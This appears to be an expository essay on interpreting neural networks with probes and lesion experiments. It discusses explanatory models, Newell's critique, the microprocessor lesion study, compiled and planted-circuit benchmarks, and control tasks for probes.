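# Interpreting neural networks by probing and lesion experiments without an explanatory model

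## Probes, lesions and explanatory models

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that an automatic training procedure sets. Its builders can therefore read every weight and still not know what steps the network follows to do its task. Two long-standing methods for studying a network are probing and lesioning. In probing, researchers try to read a chosen piece of information from the network's internal state. In lesioning, a term from the study of brain damage, they disable part of the network and see what goes wrong. Researchers can use both methods without a theory of how the network works, and people disagree about how much anyone learns that way.

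A language model is a network that predicts the next word of a text. A good one continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", so it must somehow detect that the subject is plural. Suppose a researcher can tell from the values in the model's tenth layer whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and that when she disables that layer, the model gets its verbs wrong. Both results are reliable, but several explanations fit them. The layer may hold the subject's grammatical number, which later layers use to choose the verb. It may hold the noun itself, from which the number is easy to work out, while the model determines the verb's form somewhere else. Or it may do some general processing that the model needs to continue any sentence properly. The researcher knows that the layer matters, but she can't yet say what the model computes there.

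### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of earlier layers as its input.

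Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that single neurons tend to respond to several kinds of feature, or property of the input. Researchers have therefore turned from single neurons to directions. A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 numbers, its activations h, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A direction v in that space is a fixed set of proportions across the neurons, and the sum h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … measures how strongly the activations point that way. Many researchers suspect that features correspond to directions almost at right angles to one another. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace this hypothesis to the failure of the idea that each neuron represents one feature. Only 1,000 directions in the space can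 be at exact right angles to one another, but many more can be close to it, so a layer could represent more features than it has neurons.

Most language models are transformers. At each position in the text (roughly, each word), a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input, computes something and adds the result back in. Two kinds of component do the computing. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head assigns weights to earlier positions and adds a transformed mixture of their contents to the current position. Feed-forward layers contain ordinary neurons and work on each position separately. In the sentence about the keys, some attention head presumably has to bring information from "keys" forward to the position where the model picks a verb.

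Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find useful directions in a network's activations without naming them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations h from a large learned set of directions d₁, d₂, …, so that h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … . Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients f, which pushes most coefficients to zero on any given input. In October 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team reported in its Transformer Circuits Thread that it had used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The directions have no labels, so someone still has to look at the inputs that activate each one and decide what to call it.

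### Probes and lesions

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from a network's activations. To build one for grammatical number, a researcher collects sentences, labels each subject as singular or plural, runs the sentences through the model and records the activations h at one layer. Without changing the model, she fits weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. She then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences she held back. If the probe is accurate, the layer's activations encode grammatical number, in the sense that a researcher can read it from them.

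A lesion, or ablation, disables part of the network. The researcher overwrites an activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average over many inputs, and lets the rest of the network run. She can target a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a single direction. To remove a direction v of length one, she replaces the activation vector h with h − (h · v)v, which leaves the part of h at right angles to v unchanged. If the output changes, it depended on something at that spot.

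Neither a probing result nor a lesion result identifies the operation a component performs. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that many studies treat the location of a causally relevant component as an explanation. A study may find that removing a neuron hurts performance without specifying what the neuron does. This omission causes practical problems. Work on how GPT models recall facts found that a location carrying factual information is not necessarily an effective place to edit the fact. Vilas and colleagues conjecture that earlier researchers had misjudged what the layers do because nobody had spelled out step by step how the model produces its answer.

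### What an explanatory model adds

An explanatory model is a stated hypothesis about which steps a system carries out, on which internal variables, to produce its behaviour. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives one for the verb example, in which the network locates the subject, identifies its number, then finds the corresponding number for the verb. This hypothesis specifies particular variables and the order in which the network computes them, though it may not be true of any actual network.

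In the philosophy of science, *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) sets out what such a proposal should contain. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Entities are the parts, activities are what the parts do, and organisation covers where the parts sit and in what order they act. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules (entities) that diffuse across a gap and then bind to receptors (activities). In a diagram of a mechanism as A → B → C, the arrows are the activities, and a missing arrow leaves a gap in the explanation. Machamer and colleagues call a description with such gaps a sketch. By this standard, a probe and a lesion together identify an entity and show that it does something, but not what it does.

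Their history of protein synthesis shows how much can depend on an arrow in a diagram. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells build proteins. It showed the energy source and the site of assembly correctly, but it had no step that could put the amino acids, a protein's building blocks, in order. James Watson's 1954 diagram proposed that the amino acids dropped into differently shaped holes along a molecule of RNA. Biologists could test this, because species with different proteins would need RNA with different holes. Watson turned out to be wrong, as most of the cell's RNA is very similar from one species to the next. Biologists later drew on both lines of research to find the actual mechanism, in which a messenger molecule carries the order from DNA. Although Watson's diagram was less accurate than Zamecnik's, it was easier to refute and so gave biologists a more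 precise idea of what to look for next.

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system does and why. A cash register adds prices, and one reason it should add rather than multiply is that a free item should leave the bill unchanged, whereas multiplying by its price of zero would reduce the bill to zero. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the numbers and what steps it uses to combine them. In decimal notation, one can compute 89 + 12 by adding 9 and 2, writing 1, carrying 1, and then adding 8, 1 and the carried 1. A binary machine handles the same sum as 1011001 + 0001100. The implementation level covers which gears, transistors or neurons carry out the steps. Even knowing how a system works at two of these levels leaves many possibilities open at the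 third. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned a kind of addition using Fourier transforms, which come from the mathematics of waves. Researchers understood its method only in retrospect.

He and colleagues ask every study to state the level of its main claim. Their example of an implementation-level claim is "here is a set of neurons encoding the number of the subject", and the researcher in the opening case could report exactly that. The kind of explanatory model she lacks belongs to the algorithmic level.

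Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers, and a researcher trains a probe to tell whether the units column produces a carry. The probe succeeds at a certain site, and a lesion there ruins the sums. The site might hold the carry, but both results would also occur if it held only the two units digits, as quantities used later in the calculation. A linear probe would still succeed by adding the two quantities and checking whether the total reaches ten, and the lesion would still ruin the sums.

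Once the researcher has written down both hypotheses, she can find an experiment that distinguishes them. She runs the network on 89 + 12 and replaces the activations at the site with those from 81 + 12, which has no carry. If the site holds only the carry, the network should lose the carried 1, keep everything else, and answer 91. If the site holds the units digits, the network should treat the problem as 81 + 12 and answer 93. Setting the site to zero would have produced a wrong answer in either case, with no stated reason to expect a particular one. Causal abstraction, the main formal theory of how a simple model can describe a network, builds on swaps of this kind.

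### Newell's complaint

Psychologists faced this problem long before large neural networks existed. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) commented on a symposium of experimental papers. He admired the papers but worried because he could not see the field's answers accumulating. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and explored, and 24 either-or questions that drove much of the research, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel. For example, hundreds of papers had already addressed how people report a rapid series of items that arrive in both ears at once, and a journal had just published another explanation.

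Newell argued that the same person can do the same task by quite different methods. As long as the experimenter does not know which method was used, anyone who thinks of a new one can reopen the interpretation of an old result. Averaging over different methods is worse, because it can produce a smooth regularity that describes none of them. The papers lacked what Newell called the control structure, which determines which operations run, in what order and under what conditions. A list of a programming language's primitive operations, such as adding two numbers or storing a value, does not specify this. Similarly, experiments that establish a memory store or an encoding stage add to a list of components without showing how a person uses them to do a task.

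Newell's first remedy was to build "complete processing models", programs that carry out the experimental task. Flow diagrams were not enough, because nobody can run one to see whether it performs the task. He also cited Donald Dansereau's thesis on how people multiply 17 by 638 in their heads. Dansereau's simulation had half a dozen or more parameters, such as the time one operation takes, and he estimated them in separate small experiments instead of adjusting them until the simulation fitted the final data. The results of these experiments accumulated because each one fitted into a model. Newell did not want fewer small experiments, and he hoped that the list of phenomena would double in ten years.

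Newell's argument applies only partly to neural networks. He compared the psychologist to someone who must infer a computer's machine language from the outputs of running programs, without seeing the code. Interpretability researchers have much less of this difficulty, because they can see all the weights and record every activation. But they still have to work out how their recordings fit together, and neuroscientists have since shown how difficult this is, even for a microprocessor whose design is fully known to engineers. Newell's warning about averages applies directly. A lesion that lowers a model's average accuracy on verbs may have destroyed a method that the model uses for long sentences and left the one for short sentences intact.

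### Starting without a theory

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, defends the opposite starting point in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He describes mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer networks, as "studying small pieces without an a priori theory". He grants that this looks like a strange choice, but argues that a network contains so much computation correlated with any plausible hypothesis that a researcher who starts from one will easily find illusory support for it. His example is an image classifier that contains a detector for dogs' heads. The layers just before that detector detect snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very accurately, so a linear probe will appear to find a dog detector in a layer that has not yet formed one. He considers small circuits, meaning small sets of connected components, safer to study because a researcher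 can check claims about them almost as one checks mathematics. Olah takes that point from *Zoom In*, an essay that he and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020.

A second argument is that the field is young. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), Olah and Jermyn observed that a physicist of the 1800s who tried to explain the Sun's energy would have missed the answer, because nobody knew of nuclear physics. Testing hypotheses against each other makes sense when the right one is probably among them. In a young field, researchers must first find out which hypotheses to consider, and they need rich observations for this more than a single score. Such observations can be trustworthy without a theory if they show structure too intricate to be noise or an artefact of the instrument, as the first drawings of cells under the microscope did. Olah and Jermyn add that it is very easy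 to fool oneself this way.

Newell and Olah disagree less than they seem to. Olah's dog detector is an example of a probe that succeeds but misleads, a problem Newell would have recognised. Both want an account of how the system does its task, but Olah expects researchers to build it up from parts they have already checked, whereas Newell wanted a program that performs the whole task to connect the experiments. Both plans depend on such an account existing in a form people can understand. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers, objects that this is only an assumption.

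### Choices that come before any hypothesis

An exploratory study measures or perturbs a network without a prior hypothesis about its mechanism. A hypothesis-led study derives its experiments and predictions from an explanatory model. A project can start as exploratory and become hypothesis-led, and researchers disagree about how much effort each approach deserves. The distinction concerns only hypotheses about mechanism, since exploratory researchers still make many other assumptions.

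The researcher in the verb example made half a dozen choices before she saw any data. She chose the label "singular or plural" over "one thing or several", which would sort a noun like "scissors" differently. She also chose a layer, a position in the sentence, a set of sentences, a value to replace the activations she removed and a measure of damage. Vilas and colleagues make this point against work that claims to proceed from the bottom up, which they compare to projects to map all the connections in a brain. Some neuroscientists hoped that a detailed enough map would yield explanations of thought. They were disappointed, partly because brain circuits rarely match mental operations one to one, and partly because nobody can search so large a space without some prior idea of where to look.

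Probing and lesion experiments rest on different assumptions. In probing, researchers start with a concept people already have and look for a match in the network, which is why the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) classes probing as a top-down method. Their study can thus be exploratory about the mechanism, although they chose the concept in advance. In a survey of lesions, researchers start with parts of the network and try to find out what each does, which assumes that the parts are sensible units. The obvious candidates are the architecture's neurons, heads and layers, but Sharkey and colleagues find that none of these divides a network naturally. A sparse autoencoder replaces them with learned directions, on the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions out of many. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct division. They think a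 division that is good for controlling a network's outputs may be poor for detecting deception.

Assumptions of this sort do little harm when researchers state them, because they can then be tested. Vilas and colleagues recommend asking how likely a method would be to reveal that a mechanism is absent when it is absent. The researcher studying verbs has no mechanism to test this way, but she can ask the same question about her label. She can train the same probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about grammar, and see how often it still tells singular from plural.

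## Tests on machines whose workings are already known

Researchers can test probes and lesions on a machine that people designed and understand. They study the machine as though they knew nothing about it, then compare their conclusions with its design. With a trained network, they usually have no design to compare with, so a plausible but wrong conclusion can go unnoticed. Researchers can also test a method on a network with random weights, where there is nothing to find.

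### Broken radios

The argument for such tests began with an analogy to radios. Neurologists often infer what a part of the brain does from the symptoms that follow its removal. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, the psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that a radio may howl when someone removes a part, but this doesn't make the part "a suppressor for howling". Removing a part leaves a different machine, whose remaining parts work under new conditions, and this new machine howls. Gregory accepted that the brain localises its functions very broadly, with vision in one place and memory in another, but he objected to inferring a part's job from the symptom. He had first made the argument decades earlier, to cyberneticians at Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

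The biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, took up the radio to mock his own field. A schoolteacher had once advised him to test any approach on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to repair his wife's old transistor radio, which had about a hundred parts. They remove the parts one at a time. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose loss stops the music, and because the wire leads to a long extendable object, the field names that object the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere then finds a graphite object that some radios need instead, and names it the Really Important Component. The quarrel lasts until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. (The objects are evidently two aerials.)

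The biologists end up with a complete catalogue of parts, connections and the effects of every removal. This helps them if a part has visibly burnt out, but not if several parts are out of tune, because tuning doesn't change how a part looks or what it connects to. Lazebnik thought engineers would do better because they have a formal language. A circuit diagram gives the connections and the key values of each component, so an engineer can recognise an amplifier in a device she has never seen.

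### Lesions in a microprocessor

Gregory and Lazebnik argued by analogy. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out the experiment on a real chip, the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An almost identical version ran the Atari game console. A group of enthusiasts had removed the casing from several chips with acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how the 3,510 transistors (electrical switches) connect. From this they built a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which is far more complete than anything neuroscientists have for a brain.

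Engineers know what a satisfactory explanation of the chip looks like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. To add two numbers, the chip sends them from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit, which contains adders. Each adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead anyone towards this explanation.

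They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They then lesioned each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on, and checked whether the machine still got as far as drawing the first frame of each game. Lesions to 1,565 transistors had no effect, and lesions to 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

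The chip has no part devoted to Donkey Kong, so it would be a mistake to call any of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". The game is a program in memory, and the transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that uses a certain instruction while it starts up. Every transistor needed only for that instruction will then appear specific to Donkey Kong, until someone tests a fourth game that also uses the instruction. The lesion result is true of the three games, but it depends on which games the experimenter chose.

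A researcher could easily make the same mistake with an attention head whose removal impairs verb agreement but leaves two other tasks intact. Testing the lesioned network on more tasks would narrow the possibilities.

### Reading the chip's activity

Jonas and Kording also recorded the chip without disturbing it. They counted each switch from off to on as a "spike", the term for a nerve cell's electrical pulse, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel the machine had last displayed. Neuroscientists call this plot a tuning curve. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a simple peak and others with a more complicated curve. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of the five whose curves they showed was directly related to the brightness of the next pixel. They suspected that the tuning reflected differences between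 stages of the game, which change both the picture and the processor's workload. A probe for brightness could succeed on these transistors for the same reason.

Next they averaged the activity within five regions of the chip and looked for influences between the regions, using a statistical method called Granger causality. The method compares two ways of predicting a signal Y. The first uses only Y's own past:

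Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + a₂Yₜ₋₂ + … + error

The second adds the past of another signal X:

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + a₂Yₜ₋₂ + … + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + b₂Xₜ₋₂ + … + error

X "Granger-causes" Y if adding X's past values to Y's own improves the prediction of Y, but X may still have no effect on Y. On the chip, the analysis correctly showed that the decoder influences the status bits (single digits that record facts such as whether the last result was zero) and that the registers influence the accumulator, where results of arithmetic collect. It also showed communication between two independent parts of the decoder during Donkey Kong, and it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall. Someone without the chip's design could not have told which results were correct.

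The last method, non-negative matrix factorisation, did better. Jonas and Kording arranged the activity of all 3,510 transistors over time in a table and approximated it as the product of two much smaller tables with no negative entries. This describes the whole chip's activity as a mixture of a few patterns. They chose six by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results, then compared the patterns with 25 signals known to exist inside the chip. Two patterns followed the two phases of the clock, the regular pulse that keeps the chip's parts in step, and another closely followed the signal that determines whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it.

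The processor can't run without these signals, but Jonas and Kording thought they had learned little about how it processes information. That seems fair, because every program needs a clock, so finding one doesn't show how the chip adds. They could also identify the patterns only because they had a list of 25 labelled signals to compare them with, which a neuroscientist wouldn't have.

### What would have helped

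Jonas and Kording suggest several improvements. One is to isolate a single operation. A game uses much of the chip at once, and lesions would have been much more informative if the experimenters had controlled the code and made the processor repeat one piece of arithmetic at every step. A better theory would also have helped, because if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. They also wanted analysis methods that search for hierarchy or combine data from several different processors.

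A researcher with a theory of the adder can make a specific prediction even about a lesion, as she could about the swap of activations for 89 + 12. Suppose she thinks she has found the transistor that passes on the carry from the rightmost binary place, and she fixes that carry at zero. Binary numbers end in 1 when they are odd, so the rightmost place produces a carry only when both numbers are odd, and the lost carry is worth two. She can therefore predict that every sum of two odd numbers will be two too small, so that 3 + 1 gives 2, and that all other sums will be correct. Few rival hypotheses would predict that pattern of errors, whereas nearly all of them are compatible with a game failing to start.

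Jonas and Kording doubt that anyone can guess the right theory of the brain, because the number of possible models is enormous and the data that might narrow it come from the methods they had just found inadequate. They write that people may reach the right model by guessing and refuting if the brain is simple, but otherwise may never reach it. So the experiment doesn't settle the disagreement between those who want to start from a theory and those who want to build one up from small, well-checked parts. The adder could support either side, because it is a small part that one can check almost completely, but only after somebody has thought to look for it.

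### Objections to the microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording advise scepticism about generalising from chips to brains, which differ in obvious ways. Nerve cells are analogue, work slowly and in parallel, and have far more inputs than a transistor. The brain also had no designer, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. But several differences should have made the chip easier to study. It has only one type of transistor, it behaves identically on every run, and the experimenters could record or alter any part of it.

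Trained neural networks share some of those conveniences, but they differ from the 6502 in a way that matters more for the Donkey Kong example. The 6502 is a general-purpose chip whose programs are stored outside it, whereas whatever a network has learned about a task is in its weights. Looking for a component that serves mainly one task is therefore reasonable in a network, though it was absurd in the processor. The study is better evidence that a lesion can disrupt a single task when no part is specialised for it than that specialised parts are rare.

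The range of behaviour was also narrow. The simulator was too slow to play the games for long, and nobody had reconstructed the hardware for the controls, so the experimenters simulated ten seconds of each game starting up. Many of the chip's operations may never have affected the recordings. Jonas and Kording concede this and describe their use of the methods as naive. A good neuroscientist would vary the stimulus and combine several kinds of evidence before concluding anything from one tuning curve. Jonas and Kording respond that they used the methods as graduate courses teach them, and that a method should work on a simple processor before anyone trusts it on a brain.

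The exploratory methods did recover some true structure on this chip, including two correct lines of influence, the clock, and the read-write signal. The wiring diagram was also needed to build the simulator. But the methods produced false findings as well, and nobody could have told them from the true ones without knowing the chip's design.

### Transformers compiled from programs

Researchers can apply the same test to neural networks by building a network whose algorithm they chose. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler, a program that translates human-readable code into the weights of a transformer. The code is written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and feed-forward layers can do. One RASP program computes, at each position in a string of letters, the fraction of letters so far that are x. In the compiled network, a feed-forward layer marks each x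 with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. A researcher can lesion that head, or train a probe on its output, and check her conclusion against the code.

Compiled networks don't look much like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and every feature has its own dimensions, whereas a trained network probably packs many features into overlapping directions. A method could do well on a compiled network only because of these simplifications. *Tracr* acknowledges that its networks have limited realism and rules out ever compiling a full language model this way.

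Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to make more realistic networks whose workings were still known. They trained 86 ordinary transformers to implement the programs' circuits. Each network was trained to give the right answers and to respond correctly when a component's activation was replaced with its value on another input. The output had to change exactly as it would in the original program if the component was in the planned circuit, and stay the same if it was not.

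The third requirement was essential. When Gupta and colleagues left it out, the networks still passed every test on the planned components, but components outside the plan also affected the output. A network can therefore match a hypothesis at every component the hypothesis covers while other components also affect its output.

### How well methods recover a planted circuit

Gupta and colleagues then ran five methods of circuit discovery on 16 of these networks. Each method ranks a network's connections by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. The most direct, ACDC (automated circuit discovery), works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal on one connection at a time and deletes the connection if the output hardly changes. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of all such replacements at once from the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to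 very small changes. A refined version averages gradients taken at several points. The last two methods are versions of subnetwork probing, one for components and one for connections. Both train a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while preserving its behaviour.

ACDC and the refined gradient method scored highest, with no statistically significant difference between them. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from plain attribution patching about 91% of the time, and higher than one from subnetwork probing on components 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which judged methods against circuits that people had traced by hand, had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good, so the difference appeared only when the correct circuit was known. But on a network that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters,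 ACDC did worse than every method except plain attribution patching.

These rankings may underrate the methods that rely on gradients. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, which would handicap those methods. The gradients may be small because the researchers trained the networks to pass every test perfectly, and ordinary networks may not have this problem.

Because Gupta and colleagues knew the planted circuits, they could also test whether lesions to components outside them were harmless, as they should be. Lesions that replaced an activation with its average or with its value on another input were nearly always harmless. Replacing it with zero often changed the output, wrongly suggesting that the component belonged to the circuit. In one network, which compares the proportions of opening and closing brackets, half of the components outside the circuit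 changed at least three-quarters of the outputs when set to zero. This is probably because a component can output nearly the same value on every input. Such a component contributes nothing to the calculation, but the rest of the network has adjusted to its value, so setting it to zero disrupts the network.

Even averages caused errors when the experimenters substituted them for everything outside the circuit at once. Researchers often check a proposed circuit this way, reasoning that the true one should work without the rest of the network. Here the circuits were true by construction, yet accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. In the network that computes the fraction of x's, accuracy fell to zero because Gupta and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it moved by 0.05 or more. When they allowed a change of 0.25, it rose to 84%. A researcher could therefore have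 rejected the correct circuit for that network because of the margin of error she chose.

### How closely planted networks resemble trained ones

By some measures, planted networks closely resemble trained ones. For one task, Gupta and colleagues compared the distributions of weights in a compiled network, a planted network and an ordinarily trained one. On a measure that is zero for identical distributions, the compiled network differed from the trained one by 6.87 and the planted network by 0.16. They also removed the parts of the networks that ACDC had rejected at various settings. Across those settings, the accuracy of planted networks had a correlation of 0.80 with that of trained networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks.

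Each planted network performs only one small algorithm, though, and training keeps the rest of the network from interfering. Gupta and colleagues' own figures show how unusual this is. One of their networks implements a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had traced in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In the planted network, replacing the activation of a typical circuit component with its value on another input changes 99% of the answers. In GPT-2 small, the same replacement changes about 3% of answers on average for components in the traced circuit and 1% for those outside it, and some components outside the circuit have larger effects than some inside. These averages exclude the first feed-forward layer, which the original study had not classified. Replacing that layer's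 activation changes nearly every answer.

Failures on networks with planted circuits are more informative than successes. A method that can't find a circuit when that circuit alone produces the network's output probably won't find one in GPT-2, unless some quirk of the planted network, such as its small gradients, caused the failure. A method that succeeds has passed an easy test and found the right connections, but someone would still have to work out what they compute.

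### A benchmark with one known answer

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared a wider range of methods on four language models and one network with a planted circuit for the Mary-and-John task. For the planted network, it reports the probability that a method ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing should score about 0.5. The best method, a refined form of attribution patching, scored 0.81, and one that makes no interventions scored 0.71. Random rankings scored 0.44, which suggests that a single small network gives only a rough measure.

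Exact patching replaces the signal on each connection in turn and measures the effect directly, while attribution patching only approximates that effect with less computation. Surprisingly, exact patching scored 0.28, worse than random. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that the effect of breaking connections one by one may not predict the effect of breaking several together. The first explanation seems incomplete, since random error should pull a score towards 0.5, not far below it. The second is a problem for any survey that lesions one part at a time. But a method that considers many connections at once scored 0.74 and didn't beat the best approximations either.

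Nobody has the true circuits of the four language models, so there the benchmark uses a substitute called faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole network) − m(nothing))

Here m measures how much higher the network scores the correct answer than the answer for a contrasting input, and "nothing" is the network with every component ablated. A circuit with f = 1 produces the same m by itself as the full network. Mueller and colleagues compute f for circuits of many sizes and report the average distance from 1, so lower scores are better.

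The two standards can rank methods differently. One version of attribution patching replaces activations with their averages, and another replaces them with activations from a contrasting input. On GPT-2 small, contrasting inputs did much better on faithfulness, scoring 0.03 against 0.29 for averages (lower is better). On the planted circuit, averages did slightly better, scoring 0.78 against 0.73 (higher is better). Mueller and colleagues had expected contrasting inputs to do well on faithfulness, because the scoring also uses contrasting inputs. A method can therefore score better on faithfulness by resembling the test, without getting closer to the true circuit.

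In the benchmark's second part, entrants receive an explanatory model in the form of a proposed algorithm, such as adding two-digit numbers by carrying the one. They must find where the language model stores a given variable from that algorithm, and they are scored on how often altering that location changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. The best method overall used the algorithm to learn the relevant directions. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reported substantial gains from methods that can also find variables stored non-linearly.

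The guided method's best score for the carried 1 at any layer was 65% in Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma-2 2B. These scores are hard to interpret because carrying is only a hypothesis about how the two models add. The models may represent a carried 1 that the method only partly found, or they may add in some other way, as the small transformer did with Fourier transforms.

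## What a probe can show

Researchers seldom have a design to check a trained network against, so they have to judge a probe's result by other means. A high score may reflect what the network has learned, what the probe learned during its own training, or how easy the property was to read from the input text. Much of the work on probing methods tries to separate these contributions.

### Training and scoring a probe

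*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bürger and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones, using activations from the language model Llama-3-8B. With layer 12 activations and some further processing, the probe correctly classified 94% of unambiguous test statements.

The probe for grammatical number needed only one score, w · h + b. In the general case, a linear probe computes one score per possible label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

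q(z | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Here z is a label, A is a table of weights with one row per label, and b is a list of constants. Training searches for the A and b that make the average penalty over N labelled examples as small as possible:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log q(zᵢ | hᵢ)

The penalty for an example depends on the probability the probe gave to the correct label. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is 0.15 for a probability of 0.9, 1 for a probability of 0.5, and 6.6 for a probability of 0.01.

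Splitting examples at random into training and test sets may not be enough. If "keys" appears in both, a probe for grammatical number can pass the test by memorizing that "keys" is plural. Researchers therefore often keep related examples together. One experiment in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) put all trials based on the same passage in the same set.

She also needs something to compare the score with. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov asks whether an accuracy of 87.8% is high or low. If 85% of the subjects in the test sentences are singular, a classifier that always answers "singular" does nearly as well. A stricter comparison is with a classifier trained on the text alone. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates* (2026) requires the probe, in a test on moral language, to score at least ten percentage points higher than a classifier that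 uses only which words occur.

### Control tasks

A network may encode a property in a way that no weighted sum can recover, so researchers often use a stronger probe. This is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or two hidden layers. But with enough examples, a large MLP could learn to distinguish nouns from verbs using only the identity of each word. Its high score would then reflect what the probe learned in training and would be weak evidence of what the network had computed.

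Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, a language model with two main layers, and trained probes to label each word of an English text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a part of speech at random and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be a preposition. Nothing about English could help a probe with these labels. It had to recognise each word from the activations and remember the arbitrary answer. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as the difference between its two scores:

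selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, because it was far better at memorising the control task's false parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that most probes were larger than they needed to be. When they cut the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to ten, its accuracy fell by 0.1 points and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, made little difference.

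A simple probe can also miss information. On the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the MLP reached 92.3% and the simplest probe 89.0%. Hewitt and Liang took this gap as a sign that the simplest probe could not extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. But the MLP scored 93.0% on the control version of the task, so its selectivity was slightly negative.

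Selectivity can change a comparison between layers as well as one between probes. Hewitt and Liang ran the linear part-of-speech probe on both layers of ELMo and on an untrained network that started from ELMo's own word vectors:

| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

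The probe labelled words only slightly more accurately from ELMo's second layer than from the untrained network. But it labelled them almost as well from the second layer as from the first, even though it had more trouble recognising individual words from the second layer's activations. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relied less on word identity at the second layer and more on something ELMo had learned.

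Accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe, because the probe has to recognise each word from them, so the control doesn't fully isolate what the probe contributes. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy fell substantially with all three probing methods when the experimenters replaced a trained network with a random one. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to apply the control to properties of whole sentences. A probe can reuse the random label it memorised for "dog" when the word appears in a new sentence. But if each whole sentence gets its own random label, the training labels don't help predict the label of a new sentence, so even a probe that memorises perfectly will score at chance on the test.

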